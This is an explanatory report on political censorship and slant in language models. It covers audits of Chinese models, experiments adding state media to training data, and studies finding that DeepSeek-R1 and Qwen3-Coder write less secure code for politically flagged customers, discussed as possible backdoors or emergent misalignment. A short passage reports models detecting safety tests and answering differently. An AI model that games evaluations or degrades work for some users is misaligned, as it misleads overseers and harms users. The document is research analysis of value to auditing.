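Headline figures for Chinese models range from 7% to nearly 90%. Some of this range comes from real differences between the models, but much of it comes from how researchers choose questions and score replies.

None of the question sets are a random sample of what people ask. Pan and Xu started from subjects that China was known to have censored, and Aleph Alpha picked sensitive questions by hand. A rate of 80% means that a model did badly on a list designed to be difficult, and is almost no evidence of how often an ordinary user would notice. Lim and Röttger (2026) instead wrote 36,000 realistic prompts asking models to write about 60 political issues in the United States and China. Such requests are closer to everyday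 use than a direct question about Tiananmen.

Audits also differ in what they count as a refusal. Pan and Xu's software looked for certain phrases in short replies. The Oversight Board counted a limerick with no criticism in it as a refusal, though a phrase search would have counted it as an answer. The Board had people label 1,090 replies, used these to refine its software, and then tested the software on 390 new replies, where it agreed with human judgement 97% of the time. Interpretic did not name the model that judged Qwen's answers or anyone who had checked its judgements.

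Refusals can raise or lower a model's score, depending on how they are counted. Ozerov's charts let the reader count them as neutral, as pro-China or not at all. Suppose a model refuses 60 of 100 questions, criticises China in 30 answers and supports it in 10. If refusals count as 0, its average is (10 − 30) / 100 = −0.2, which leans against China. If they count as +1, the average is (70 − 30) / 100 = +0.4, which leans towards China. If they are left out, it is (10 − 30) / 40 = −0.5. The choice matters most for DeepSeek, because it refuses so often.

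"Balanced" is harder to define than "refused". In Aleph Alpha's test, Mistral Small gave balanced answers 92% of the time and Claude Sonnet 5 only 70%, but in Ozerov's ranking, Mistral Large 4 was more pro-China than Claude Opus 5.5. The tests covered different models, but their definitions may also have affected the results. An answer that only criticises China gets the least pro-China score from Vals, but could score poorly on a test of balance because it leaves out the government's case. Some questions also have a factual answer. An account of June 1989 that gives equal weight to the claim that nobody died in Tiananmen Square and to the evidence of killings across Beijing may look balanced, but would mislead many readers.

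Some testers avoid defining balance by using another model as the standard. *Attempting to quantify Chinese bias in open source LLMs* measures bias as distance from the answers of a Mistral model, which its author treats as unbiased. This method can't detect any slant in Mistral's answers, and a more accurate model could look biased for disagreeing with Mistral. The comparison is still useful for finding differences between Chinese developers, which the author took as a sign that the companies have some freedom over how much to censor.

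Models may also behave differently when they can tell they are being tested. Ozerov saw much more of this when Vals demanded yes-or-no answers, with models reasoning about which response the tester expected. Chow (2026), in *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests*, reports that within a few months Chinese models went from almost never noticing tests to noticing them nearly as often as American models. A model that recognises a political audit could give more careful answers than it gives the public, so future audits may need to hide their questions among ordinary tasks.

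Many testers of Chinese models benefit when the models do badly. Aleph Alpha sells AI to governments and companies that want to avoid depending on foreign suppliers. Interpretic and Hirundo publish modified versions of Qwen, and each measured the improvement in its own product. LatticeFlow AI's *Political Bias Grows as the Adoption of Chinese AI Models Accelerates* (2026) is a press release for the company's own benchmark, which it calls the first independent framework for measuring political bias in AI models, although Pan and Xu had published theirs seven months earlier.

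Government testers have interests too. CAISI is part of the US Department of Commerce. When CAISI released its DeepSeek report, NIST quoted Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick as saying the results showed that "American AI dominates" and that relying on foreign AI was "dangerous and shortsighted".

Some of Interpretic's and Hirundo's claims have support elsewhere, despite the companies' interest in the results. Albergotti (2026), in *Censorship in Chinese AI models can be undone, new research shows*, describes a DeepSeek model that denied there was any evidence of detention camps for Uyghurs. A second model, which developers had trained on the first one's output, acknowledged "internment-type facilities". This makes it plausible that Interpretic and Hirundo reduced Qwen's censorship. However, Interpretic warns that a full answer is not necessarily correct, and nobody had independently replicated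 either company's figures by 1 November 2026.

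## Experiments on training data: state media added, subjects removed

Audits of finished models cannot show how much of a political slant comes from the training data and how much from what the developer did afterwards. To separate the two, researchers have to change the training data and keep everything else the same. In *State media control influences large language models* (*Nature*, May 2026), Waight, Yang and colleagues added Chinese state news to a model's training data and measured how its answers about China changed. Other teams removed a subject before training, either dangerous biology or toxic language. None removed politics, so their results apply only partly to political screening.

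### State media in Chinese web text

Chinese state news can reach models built by developers with no connection to China, because developers everywhere train on text from the web. Waight and colleagues looked for it in the roughly 189 million Chinese documents in CulturaX, a public dataset of web pages. They compared these documents with two collections of state-coordinated media, meaning news text that a government has scripted or selected. One held 530,694 articles that party-run and commercial Chinese newspapers had published on the central government's orders. The other held 198,872 articles from Xuexi Qiangguo, an app that teaches Xi Jinping Thought.

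A web page counted as a match if it shared so many five-word sequences with a state article that one had probably copied the other, or both had copied a third text. The team chose the cut-off after research assistants read sample pairs and judged which showed copying. About 3.1 million documents matched, or 1.64% of the total. Documents that mentioned football or the weather matched at about the same rate. Among documents that named political leaders or institutions, the rate ranged from 3.28% to 23.98%, depending on the term.

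By the paper's count, the matches outnumber documents from Chinese-language Wikipedia by about 41 to 1. That ratio overstates the difference because it includes copies of state text from anywhere on the web, but only Wikipedia pages on Wikipedia's own site. When the team searched for copied Wikipedia text in the same way, the ratio was still 12 to 1.

Only 12% of the matching documents came from a known government or news site. The rest came from pages where people had reposted the text or reused its stock phrases. A developer who blocked every official outlet to exclude Chinese state media could therefore still train on most of this material.

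OpenAI and Anthropic do not publish their training data, so the researchers tested whether the companies' models could reproduce text from state-coordinated media. They picked the 1,000 twenty-word phrases most typical of such media, gave each model the first ten words of each phrase and checked whether it produced a close copy of the rest. Five GPT and Claude models completed between 3% and almost 10% of the phrases. The models completed these phrases at least as often as they completed 1,000 phrases typical of ordinary Chinese web pages.

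Official Chinese uses many set phrases, so a model might correctly guess the ending of a phrase it had never seen. The team checked for this and estimated that the state phrases were harder to predict than the ordinary ones. The models had very likely seen the text in training, although the test does not show how much of it they saw or whether it affected their answers.

### Adding state news to a model

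To measure the effect on answers, Waight and colleagues continued the pre-training of Llama 2 13B, a version of Meta's Llama with 13 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model). They chose it partly because it had seen very little Chinese text. They trained three copies, each on a different set of Chinese documents:

- **Scripted news:** newspaper articles that the government had written.
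- **Non-scripted news:** articles from state-controlled newspapers that the government had not scripted, matched to the scripted ones by topic, year and length.
- **Web text:** a random sample of CulturaX documents of similar length, without those that overlapped with state-coordinated media.

Training on the web text shows the effect of more Chinese text, and training on the non-scripted news shows the effect of Chinese newspapers in general. Any further change in the copy trained on scripted news therefore probably comes from the scripts.

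All the copies and the original model then received the same post-training in English. The researchers asked them 144 questions about China in Chinese and had GPT-4o choose whether the new copy's answer or the original's was more favourable to the country. If the added text had no effect, GPT-4o would choose the new copy's answer about half the time.

After 6,400 examples of scripted news, it won almost 80% of the time. The other two sets of documents also made answers more favourable, but less so. The answers to "Is China an autocracy?" after 64,000 examples show the difference.

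| Text added | Answer, translated from Chinese |
|---|---|
| None | China is an autocratic country |
| Web text | China is an autocratic state led by the Communist Party |
| Non-scripted news | China is not autocratic and has a "hybrid" political system |
| Scripted news | China is not autocratic and is "a democratic country" |

Some questions did not produce this order. When asked whether China's local elections were fair, the copy trained on web text said they were and wrongly described a multi-party system. The copy trained on non-scripted news also called them fair, but added that the government might influence the results. Single answers can mislead, so the evidence is in the totals over 144 questions.

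A win rate of 80% also measures how often the new answer was more favourable, not by how much. The team therefore had GPT-4o rate each answer without comparing it to the original model's. Scripted news again had the largest effect.

The change was strongest for questions about China in simplified Chinese, the script the articles used. It carried over to traditional Chinese and Japanese, less to Korean, and to some extent to English. The most affected languages share many characters with simplified Chinese, and the model processes those characters as the same units of text. Answers about other countries changed much less, so the model had not simply become more positive about governments.

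The experiment gave similar results with Llama 3.1 8B, a newer and smaller model. But the effect shrank when the researchers translated the post-training examples into Chinese. These examples were general, nonpolitical instructions, so even ordinary post-training seems able to weaken a slant that a model picked up from its data.

Two features of the experiment probably made the effect larger than it would be in a commercial model. The state news came last in Llama's training, and recent training text influences models more strongly, whereas a developer would normally mix such articles with the rest of the training data. The scripted articles were also more tightly controlled than most of the text that Chinese media rules affect. Waight and colleagues therefore present the experiment as evidence that state media can change a model's answers in this way, but the experiment does not measure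 how much state media has changed ChatGPT.

### Censored and uncensored encyclopaedias

A government can also influence training data by removing text from the web before any developer collects it. Eddie Yang and Margaret Roberts studied this in *Censorship of online encyclopedias* (2021). They compared Baidu Baike, an online encyclopaedia that follows China's censorship rules, with Chinese-language Wikipedia, which doesn't follow them and is blocked in China.

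Yang and Roberts trained a separate set of word embeddings on each encyclopaedia. Word embeddings represent each word as a list of numbers based on the words that appear near it. Words used in similar contexts get similar numbers, so researchers can measure whether "democracy" is closer to approving or disapproving adjectives. The two sets differed in how they linked adjectives to democracy, freedom, collective action and figures in Chinese history. They then used the embeddings in programs that classified news headlines as positive or negative, and the choice of encyclopaedia affected the results.

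No one had trained these programs to follow a political line, so the difference came from the text. Censorship could have caused it, but so could differences in the two encyclopaedias' writers, readers and choice of subjects. Word embeddings are also far simpler than language models and cannot answer questions. Waight and colleagues cite the study as earlier evidence that state control of media leads to more favourable output. Their Llama experiment allows firmer conclusions about cause, because the researchers chose the training text for each copy of the model.

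### The same question in Chinese and English

Outsiders cannot retrain a commercial model, so Waight and colleagues looked for an indirect sign of the same effect. If Chinese-language state news makes a model more favourable to China mainly when people write to it in Chinese, commercial models should give different answers to the same question in Chinese and English.

The team first tested GPT-3.5. Nine research assistants read pairs of answers, one to a question in Chinese and one to the same question in English, and chose the more favourable. The team translated one answer in each pair so that the assistants could not tell which was which. For 70 questions about China, the assistants chose the answer to the Chinese version 75.3% of the time. For 191 questions about other subjects, they did so 52.8% of the time, which is close to chance, though on some of these questions they clearly favoured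 one language or the other.

The researchers then used AI judges to test more models on more questions. The gap between the languages was wider in larger models.

| Model | Answer to the Chinese question judged more favourable to China |
|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet | 68.8% |
| GPT-3.5 | 72.6% |
| GPT-4o | 84.0% |
| Claude Opus | 88.2% |

Models may favour China more when asked in Chinese because people who write in Chinese think better of China, with or without state media. This is unlikely to be the whole explanation, since several models were also more favourable to Russia and North Korea when asked in Chinese, but showed no clear pattern for the United States or Britain. National pride among Chinese writers would not explain a more favourable view of North Korea, but gentle coverage of friendly governments in Chinese media might. Post-training could also contribute, because developers may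 do less of it in Chinese and so correct fewer slanted answers.

The team also tested models on 952 questions that real users had asked in ChatGPT conversations and on two Chinese question-and-answer sites, all mentioning Xi Jinping or the Communist Party. All the models again answered more favourably in Chinese.

They also examined 98 Chinese-language conversations with ChatGPT about Chinese politics. In about 47% of them, users asked it to write something, often a school essay or a work document, and in about 30% they asked for information or an opinion. A slanted answer can therefore end up in text that someone else reads without knowing a chatbot wrote it.

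### Thirty-seven other countries

If media control causes the language gap, the gap should also appear in other countries that restrict their press. Waight and colleagues chose 37 countries other than China, each home to at least 70% of the world's speakers of its national language. Most of the text in such a language probably comes from that country, so the country's media rules affect a large share of a model's training text in that language. Spanish would not qualify, because no single government controls most of the Spanish-language press.

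The researchers asked GPT and Claude models 4,941 questions about these countries, their leaders and their institutions, in English and in the national language. They compared the answers with each country's score on Reporters Without Borders' World Press Freedom Index. In countries with less press freedom, the answers in the national language were more favourable to the government than those in English. In countries with the freest press, the answers in the national language were similar or slightly more critical.

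This is a correlation, and countries with a controlled press differ from others in many ways, such as how much of their writing is online. The pattern remained when the team used other measures of press freedom. It generally held when they replaced English with Spanish or Chinese as the comparison language, though not for Claude Sonnet with Chinese. It did not appear when they asked about the United States and China in the same national languages, so these languages do not simply produce more favorable answers about every government.

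A small side study examined vaccine schedules, which differ between countries but involve no propaganda. The results suggested that public health agencies can also influence a model's answers, particularly in a language spoken mainly in one country. This supports the general explanation that a model draws on whatever an institution has published widely in the language of the question. It also means that when a model answers differently in two languages, the difference alone does not prove that propaganda caused it.

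State media probably has a further advantage in training data. Its articles are usually free to read, while many independent newspapers charge for access. The *New York Times* and others have also sued to keep AI companies from using their work. If more independent outlets withhold their articles, state media could make up a larger share of the training data.

The researchers found no sign that governments had deliberately tried to influence chatbots in this way. In their Good Authority article, *State media control impacts the output of U.S.-based LLMs*, they write that they expect governments to try in the future if they are not doing so already.

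### Repeating the tests on newer models

The *Nature* paper spent almost a year and a half in review, and by then its models were obsolete, so the team repeated much of the work on newer ones and put the results on a companion website. For *Model Audit*, they asked the same 828 questions in Chinese and English of nine models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Grok 4.3 and DeepSeek V4 Pro. Every model was more favourable to China's leaders and institutions in Chinese than in English.

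DeepSeek V4 Pro had a fairly small gap, and judges preferred the answer to the Chinese question 59% of the time. The gap was small because its English answers were already strongly favourable to China and described the country's system as "whole-process people's democracy", an official slogan. *Cross-Model Audit* ranked V4 Pro as the model most favourable to China in both languages. A small language gap can therefore mean that a model has little slant or that it has the same strong slant in every language. A company could also remove the gap by translating every question into English behind the scenes, which would hide the sign of state influence without removing the influence.

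The older tests had already found a similar difference between companies. DeepSeek-R1's answers about China were more favourable than GPT-4o's on 99% of the questions. Both companies presumably trained on Chinese state news, so post-training in China probably accounts for much of that difference.

*Cross-National Audit* repeated the comparison of 37 countries and again found more favourable answers where the press was less free. The newer results exclude any question that a model refused in either language, whereas in the earlier paper refusals went to the judges like any other answer. This change matters most for DeepSeek V4 Pro, which refused about a third of the questions about the 37 countries, compared with 2.5% for GPT-5.5.

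Newer models also completed more of the state phrases from memory, according to *Memorization Evidence*. Some of that increase may come from changes to the test. The newer models were told to continue the text without comment and could write replies up to four times as long, which gave them more chances to produce the phrase. The claim that these models have memorised state text is well supported, but the size of the increase is uncertain.

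### Removing a subject before training

Waight and colleagues' experiments show that adding text to the training data can change a model's political answers. China's rules on training data rely on the idea that a model won't produce what it never read. The best test of that idea is the biological weapons experiment by O'Brien and colleagues. Their models, trained on filtered data, lacked the dangerous knowledge but kept their other abilities. The models had 6.9 billion parameters and resisted further training on about 300 million tokens (short pieces of text).

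Experiments found that filtering toxic language, such as insults and slurs, out of training data also made models slightly worse at recognising it. *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data* (2023) tested models with 1.5 billion parameters trained on the Pile, a large public dataset. In the strictest of three tests, a filter removed the most toxic 9% of the documents. The model produced about 18% less toxic text by the paper's combined score, but was about 1% worse at recognising toxic text. Both effects were much smaller with a lighter filter that removed under 1% of the documents.

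Even a 1% loss matters to a company that wants its model to help with moderation. A model needs to have seen hate speech to detect it. Similarly, a company that removed all criticism of the Chinese government from its training data might make its model worse at spotting such criticism in users' questions. It would then depend more on keyword lists and separate classification models.

*When Bad Data Leads to Good Models* (2025) found a further reason not to filter. The researchers trained models with about one billion parameters on mixtures of clean and toxic text. Models trained on more toxic text produced more of it at first, but they also formed a clearer internal representation of toxicity, more separate from other features, which made the toxicity easier to suppress afterwards. Beyond some point, adding toxic data seemed to make the models harder to steer again.

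If the same holds for politics, a company could get a more compliant model by training it on forbidden material and then training it not to repeat that material. That would support Alibaba's argument for lighter control of data and stricter control of answers. But the experiment tested only toxicity, and its researchers leave open whether other traits behave the same way.

### How far this carries over to politics

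The experiments on biology and toxic language reached different conclusions partly because they removed different kinds of material. A model is unlikely to infer specialised laboratory methods from ordinary text, but a model trained on few insults can still produce them because they use common words.

Political screening covers both facts and opinions, but filtering is likely to work better against facts about particular people and events. A model cannot supply the name of a little-known dissident if it has never read it. Criticism of one-party rule is harder to filter out, because a model that has read about elections, courts and corruption in other countries could apply the same arguments to China, even if the developer had removed every document that did so.

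Even facts about events are hard to filter by keyword. A memoir might refer to the crackdown of June 1989 only as "that summer", and a keyword list that caught this phrase would also remove much harmless writing.

Filtering by source has a similar weakness because it can miss text copied to other sites. Most of the state text in CulturaX was on sites other than government or news sites, and banned text probably spreads similarly. China's limit of 5% forbidden content per source would exclude a website devoted to dissident writing, but not a large forum where users had copied a few of its articles.

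A Chinese developer also wants its model to know enough Chinese history to answer permitted questions, and filtering out every document that mentions a forbidden event would remove some of that knowledge.

Filtering might also work less well on larger models. The filtered models had between one and seven billion parameters, far fewer than the largest commercial models. A larger model retains more of the rare facts in its training data, so it might learn about an event from the few documents a filter missed. None of these experiments tested this for a political subject.

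A direct test would need two models trained identically, except that one model's training data contained nothing about a chosen event, such as the 2019 Hong Kong protests. Researchers could then check which questions about the event the filtered model could answer, how quickly it learned the missing facts and whether the filtering changed its answers about other protests.

### Telling missing knowledge from withheld knowledge

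A model that gives no useful answer about a forbidden event may never have learned about it, or may have learned not to talk about it. Some further training or a different way of asking may bring out facts the model has already learned, but anyone trying to correct it has to supply the ones it never learned.

Asking a model the same question many times can show that it knows a fact, as Casademunt and colleagues found with Qwen3, but showing that it lacks a fact is much harder. A handful of wrong answers is weak evidence, because a model that gives the right answer one time in 20 will fail to give it in ten attempts about 60% of the time. Researchers would need about 60 attempts for a 95% chance of seeing the right answer at least once.

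The prompt must not contain the fact, and web search must be off, because a model with a gap in its knowledge could otherwise read the answer and repeat it, as the filtered biology models did. Changing how the model responds can help without supplying new facts, as it did when researchers made R1 reason before answering.

Researchers can also train a model to answer openly on some political subjects and then ask it about others. If its answers include correct facts that were not in the new training data, it must have learned them earlier. The filtered biology models relearned their missing subject slowly, so a model that starts answering well almost at once was probably withholding what it had already learned.

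Results from retrained models need careful interpretation because most tests do not separate knowledge from willingness to answer. Nous Research's *Introducing Arete-27B* (2026) partly separates the two. Nous, a company that publishes modified open-weight models, retrained Alibaba's Qwen3.8-27B to "reinforce Western values", using another model, Inkling, as the teacher. It then tested the original and retrained versions, along with several other models, on 803 prompts about subjects such as free expression, surveillance and democracy.

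Each prompt came with two to four facts from a published article. An AI judge, Grok 4.7, checked whether the answer stated, missed or contradicted each fact, and scored the answer from 0 to 5. The judge separately recorded whether the answer adopted the Chinese government's account as its own. If it did, the judge had to quote the phrase that showed this.

| Model | Average fact score (0 to 5) | Answers that adopted the official account |
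|---|---|---|
| Inkling (the teacher) | 3.96 | 0.3% |
| Mistral Large 4 | 3.65 | 0.3% |
| GLM 5.3 | 3.10 | 15% |
| Arete-27B (Qwen after retraining) | 2.98 | 0.9% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 2.58 | 0.5% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 2.39 | 16% |
| Qwen3.8-27B (before retraining) | 2.32 | 22% |

The two scores measure different problems. GLM 5.3, a Chinese model, had a higher fact score than Google's Gemma 4 31B but was far more likely to repeat the official account. Gemma hardly ever repeated it, but its fact score was only about 0.3 points above Qwen's. Gemma and Qwen are similar in size, so Qwen's low fact score probably reflects the limits of smaller models as well as screening.

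Retraining nearly eliminated the official account from Qwen's answers, but the reason its fact score rose is less clear. An answer that contradicts even one fact scores 0, regardless of how many others it gets right, and so does a missing answer. Qwen's score could therefore have risen considerably just because it stopped contradicting facts it had already learned. The retraining may also have added some facts, although Nous removed training prompts that overlapped with the test. Nous both designed the test and published the retrained model, so it had an interest in showing a large improvement.

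The same doubt applies to Interpretic AI's edited version of this Qwen model, whose censored answers fell from 98 to four out of 113. A fuller answer can still be wrong, as Perplexity's retrained R1 was about Qin Yongmin. Researchers would have to check each fact in a modified Qwen's new answers against independent sources to find out whether it had recovered knowledge or was making things up.

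## Effects on other countries' politics, computer code and general ability

The evidence so far mostly concerns Chinese models' answers about China. An Estonian newspaper that asks a model about Estonia's parliament, or an American shop that uses one to write a login page, may not care how the model describes the 1989 Tiananmen crackdown. Screening matters to these users only if it also changes output that the rules were not aimed at, which is called spillover. Researchers have looked for spillover in answers about other countries and in computer code. Critics of China's rules also argue that screening makes Chinese models weaker and less popular in general.

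### Forty questions about 37 places

The widest test of answers about other countries comes from the Central European Institute of Asian Studies (CEIAS), a research institute in Bratislava. For *Chinese LLMs and the spillover effects of political alignment* (2026), CEIAS asked four Chinese models in April 2026 the same 40 questions about each of 36 countries and Taiwan. The questions covered topics from cuisine and geography to elections, ethnic minorities and surveillance. Some were about a country's position on an international matter, such as the war in Ukraine.

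When asked how Australia views the current international order, Kimi K2.5 began with a sentence about Australia's commitment to peace, then continued: "Under the leadership of the Communist Party of China, China consistently upholds peaceful development". The rest of the answer was about China's goodwill towards Australia and did not mention any Australian policy.

CEIAS had Claude, Anthropic's model, score every answer by how far China had displaced the country in the question:

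- **0:** the answer is about the right country, and any mention of China is relevant.
- **1:** the answer includes a few unnecessary references to China.
- **2:** material about China replaces much of the material about the country.
- **3:** the answer barely discusses the country and resembles official Chinese rhetoric.

The scores do not measure accuracy. An answer that got every fact about Kenya wrong would still score 0 if it stayed on Kenya.

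The English test produced 5,760 answers, excluding Taiwan, which CEIAS counted separately. Claude gave 551 of them (9.6%) a score of 2 or 3, and about 68% of these were complete diversions. The rate was 24% on the ten worst topics (roughly 350 of 1,440 answers), which leaves about 5% on the other 30. All four models gave clear answers to questions about food, geography, history and education.

| Model | Ten most sensitive topics, English | The same topics, Mandarin | All 40 questions about Taiwan |
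|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.5 | 41% | 83% | 87.5% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 35% | 75% | 90% |
| Qwen 3.5 | about 14% | about 14% | 97.5% |
| GLM-5 | 8% | 62% | 50% |
| Average | 24% | 59% | 81% |

China's rules cannot fully explain the English results, because all four companies operate under the same standard and their models behaved very differently. When asked how a country treats its political opposition, Moonshot's Kimi diverted to China 69% of the time and DeepSeek 19%. The average for all four models was 23%, which implies that Qwen and GLM together gave only one diverted answer.

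All four models did badly when asked about a country's policy on Taiwan, with rates from 42% for GLM to 86% for Qwen. That question accounts for more than half of Qwen's 14% rate in English. It is also the hardest to score, because an honest answer about Brazil's Taiwan policy, for example, has to discuss Beijing, and the score depends on how much discussion Claude counted as too much.

Whether the country was friendly or hostile to China made little difference. The diverted answers used the same few phrases about "win-win cooperation" and non-interference for every country, which suggests that words such as "human rights" set off a learned response regardless of the country. Naseh and colleagues had seen a similar effect on a small scale, when 30 censored answers about Taiwan changed a Qwen model's replies on other political subjects.

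The national standard gives companies little reason to fix this. The questions that a model must answer cover China's own system, history and culture, not Australian politics. Kimi's reply about Australia was not a refusal and contained none of the 31 risks, so an assessor could pass it.

### Mandarin, Taiwan and the limits of the test

The average on the ten sensitive topics rose from 24% in English to 59% in Mandarin. GLM changed the most, from 8% to 62%, so a buyer who tested it only in English would have thought it nearly free of the problem. Qwen hardly changed. The most likely reason for the rise is that companies write most of their political training examples and test questions in Chinese.

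Lim and Röttger studied slant in longer pieces of writing. They report in *Bias in the East, Bias in the West* that language affected slant more than a model's origin did on issues related to China. Pan and Xu found that origin mattered more than language for refusals.

The models seem to treat Taiwan separately and more strictly. Qwen gave a useful answer to only one of the 40 questions about it, and even GLM failed half of them. When CEIAS asked about Taiwan's national cuisine, Qwen first responded that the island was "an inalienable part of China", then described its food as a component of Chinese cuisine. Such answers could cause problems for travel companies as well as foreign ministries.

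CEIAS asked each model each question only once per language. It set the models to give nearly the same reply every time, so repeating a question would have added little, but rewording it might have changed the result. The rate for one model on one topic is based on 36 answers. Kimi's 69% on political opposition therefore has a margin of error of about 15 percentage points, though the averages over ten topics are much more precise.

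The use of Claude as the judge is a bigger weakness. CEIAS acknowledges that it did not use a panel of human readers who did not know which model had written each answer. It also tested no American or European model, so we don't know what share of ordinary answers Claude would mark as diverted. This hardly matters for replies like the one about Australia, which anyone can recognise as diverted, but it matters for the borderline scores of 2.

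CEIAS reached the models through OpenRouter, a service that passes each request to one of several companies hosting the model. A host can add hidden instructions or run a modified version. The results therefore show what an OpenRouter customer would have received in April 2026, and could reflect training, a host's instructions or both. CEIAS ran the Mandarin test almost four weeks after the English one, so a change of host could explain part of the difference between languages.

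Findings from Estonia and Japan offer some support. CEIAS designed its test after Estonia's foreign intelligence agency examined DeepSeek's answers on Estonian security. Axios quotes the agency's finding that DeepSeek "conceals key information" and inserts Chinese propaganda. Ito and Takaguchi (2025), in *Exporting Ideologies via AI?*, found that some Chinese models retrained by Japanese companies still gave answers that were politically correct by Chinese standards. Users of such products might not know they were built on a Chinese model.

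### Insecure code from DeepSeek-R1

*Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025), by the American security company CrowdStrike, examines whether political references in a prompt affect the code DeepSeek-R1 writes. CrowdStrike ran the full open-weight model itself, so DeepSeek's external filters could not interfere. It gave the model 50 programming tasks, keeping each task the same while changing a hidden instruction that named the customer, such as a bank based in Taiwan or a healthcare provider run by Uyghurs. It ran each task five times with each of 121 versions of the instruction, for a total of 30,250 requests.

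R1 wrote vulnerable code 19% of the time when no customer was named, and 27.2% of the time when the instruction mentioned an industrial control system based in Tibet. That is a rise of 8.2 percentage points, or a relative increase of 43%, which CrowdStrike rounds up to "almost 50%" and also describes as "up to 50%". Many readers will have taken the latter to mean that half of the code was insecure, or that the rate rose by 50 percentage points to 69%.

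R1 wrote about 27 insecure programs per hundred for the Tibetan customer, compared with its usual 19. Separately, CrowdStrike asked it for a complete web app for a Uyghur community centre. R1 built sign-up forms and an administrator's page but didn't check who was logged in, so the whole app was open to anyone. CrowdStrike repeated the request, and every version had severe flaws. A website R1 built for a football fan club also had flaws, but they were much milder.

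The Tibet figure is weaker evidence than it looks. Each version of the instruction produced 250 programs, so 27.2% means 68 programs, compared with about 48 at the baseline rate. A gap that large would arise by chance about three times in 100. But CrowdStrike compared 120 versions with the baseline, so about six would have passed the usual 5% significance test even if no customer's name had any effect. The company does not mention correcting for the number of comparisons. It does report significant results for several related triggers, including Falun Gong, Uyghurs and Tibet, which is better evidence than one striking example.

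An AI judge rated which programs were insecure, and it agreed with a human expert on 91% of 85 sampled programs. Random mistakes would mostly make the difference harder to detect, but code written for a Tibetan customer may mention Tibet, and that could have affected the judge's ratings.

At least one attempt to repeat the result failed. In *Unsuccessful attempt at getting DeepSeek-R1 to generate more vulnerable code*, gersonkroiz describes trying two of the triggers and a neutral instruction on 20 tasks, five times each. The replies showed no noticeable difference, even with a simpler judging method. gersonkroiz warns that CrowdStrike had left out details of its method and that the people repeating it had no background in security. The test was also small, with 100 programs per instruction, so it would miss a real rise from 19% to 27.2% about seven times in ten.

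CrowdStrike's figures on refusals are much clearer. R1 refused to write code for Falun Gong 45% of the time, while Western models almost always complied. R1's reasoning often described the group as sensitive, then focused on the technical work and laid out a detailed plan, sometimes with pieces of code, before the final reply said it could not assist. There was no filter between CrowdStrike and the model, so the refusals must have come from R1's training.

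### Qwen3-Coder and the defence contractors

Later studies tested newer models that developers were using for code. Booz Allen's *What's in America's Code* tried 27 combinations of organisation and country in a hidden instruction. According to Help Net Security's *The security questions around Chinese AI coding models in U.S. software*, the May 2026 test ran more than 2,800 trials on four Chinese models and Claude Opus 4.6. Three of the Chinese models wrote more vulnerable code for a US government customer. Qwen3-Coder had the largest increase, about 130% in relative terms. If the trials were spread evenly, each model had only about 20 per combination, so results for any one customer would be rough. Booz Allen is a large contractor to the US government, and its report recommends keeping untrusted models out of government systems.

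Hirundo, a company that modifies AI models to remove unwanted behaviour, then ran a narrower test with a stricter measure of insecurity (Luria, 2026, *Chinese AI Writes Weaker Code for Beijing’s Adversaries*). It had Qwen3-Coder build one kind of web service, where users sign up, log in and store a private secret, and changed only the customer. Hirundo then started each app and attacked it with ready-made exploits from BaxBench, a public security test, instead of asking an AI judge to read the code. An app counted as hackable if at least one attack worked.

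Hirundo built 190 apps for a US defence contractor and 190 for a Chinese one. The attacks broke into 70% of the US contractor's apps and 59% of the Chinese contractor's. Hirundo also edited the model's weights to remove its alignment with the Chinese Communist Party, then repeated the tests. SecurityLab, a Russian security news site, gives fuller figures in *Скрытый коммунизм в строках кода или обычная криворукость?* (2026).

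| What Hirundo measured | Customer and comparison | Original model | Edited model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hackable apps | US contractor / Chinese contractor | 70% / 59% | 56% / 55% |
| Apps that let users read each other's secrets | Hong Kong democracy group / neutral | 47% / 37% | 26% / 30% |
| Hackable apps, after an instruction to write secure code | US contractor / neutral | 74% / 59% | 49% / 48% |

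The most common flaw was that the app checked that a user had logged in, but not that the secret belonged to that user. Ordinary checks may miss this. SecurityLab reports that when Hirundo ran an automatic code scanner on 1,840 of the apps, the scanner flagged two, while live attacks succeeded against 1,144.

The difference between the contractors is 11 percentage points, though the margin of error allows for anything from about one point to 21. Taken alone, each of the three gaps in the original model would arise by chance about two times in 100. But Hirundo could have reported other gaps, since each of these three pairs a different customer with a different comparison or measure.

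Hirundo also built the study around the task that showed the clearest gap. A company that tries 20 tasks on an unbiased model can expect one of them to show a "significant" difference by chance. Even if the bias is real, the task where it looks largest will usually exaggerate it, so the gap is probably smaller than 11 points across a programmer's usual work.

Luria acknowledges that BaxBench's public ranking scores only apps that pass a full test of whether they work, and that most of this model's apps would have failed it. Hirundo therefore attacked every app that ran. Uren (2026), in *Chinese AI Can Learn to Love the West*, points out that the model failed most of the time even for the Chinese contractor. Anyone who put its code online without a security review would be taking a large risk, whoever the customer was.

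### Why a gap does not prove sabotage

Hirundo describes the findings by CrowdStrike and Booz Allen as early evidence of "backdoors", a word that normally means a deliberate hidden weakness. But CrowdStrike thinks it unlikely that DeepSeek trained R1 to write insecure code. It suggests the cause is emergent misalignment, in which training a model on one narrow kind of behaviour unexpectedly makes it behave badly elsewhere. If R1 learned to associate Falun Gong and Uyghurs with disapproval, their names might make its work worse in general.

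Naseh and colleagues found that smaller models trained on R1's output kept almost none of its political censorship. But CrowdStrike found that one such model, based on Llama, often had even stronger biases in its code than R1 did. If political training caused both problems, this model should have had less of each. The two effects may have separate causes, or the code result may partly reflect how CrowdStrike measured it.

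Other possible causes involve no politics. A model may write longer programs with more features for a defence contractor than for a football club, and longer programs offer more places for mistakes. "US defence contractor" and "Chinese defence contractor" are more alike, but Hirundo did not include a French or an Indian one, so it is hard to know whether the model treats Americans badly, treats Chinese customers well or varies with any change of wording.

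Hirundo's best evidence for a political cause is the edited model, in which the gaps almost vanished. Hirundo says it made the edit without using any programming tasks or any of the test's customers. The model ran on Hirundo's own computers, so the original gap must have come from the weights, not a filter at Alibaba. But the edit also changed results for customers with no political connection. Leaks in their apps fell from 37% to 30%. So the edit may have changed how the model writes code in general, or made it less sensitive to any description of a customer. A useful control would be to remove an unrelated trait in the same way and see whether the gaps also shrink.

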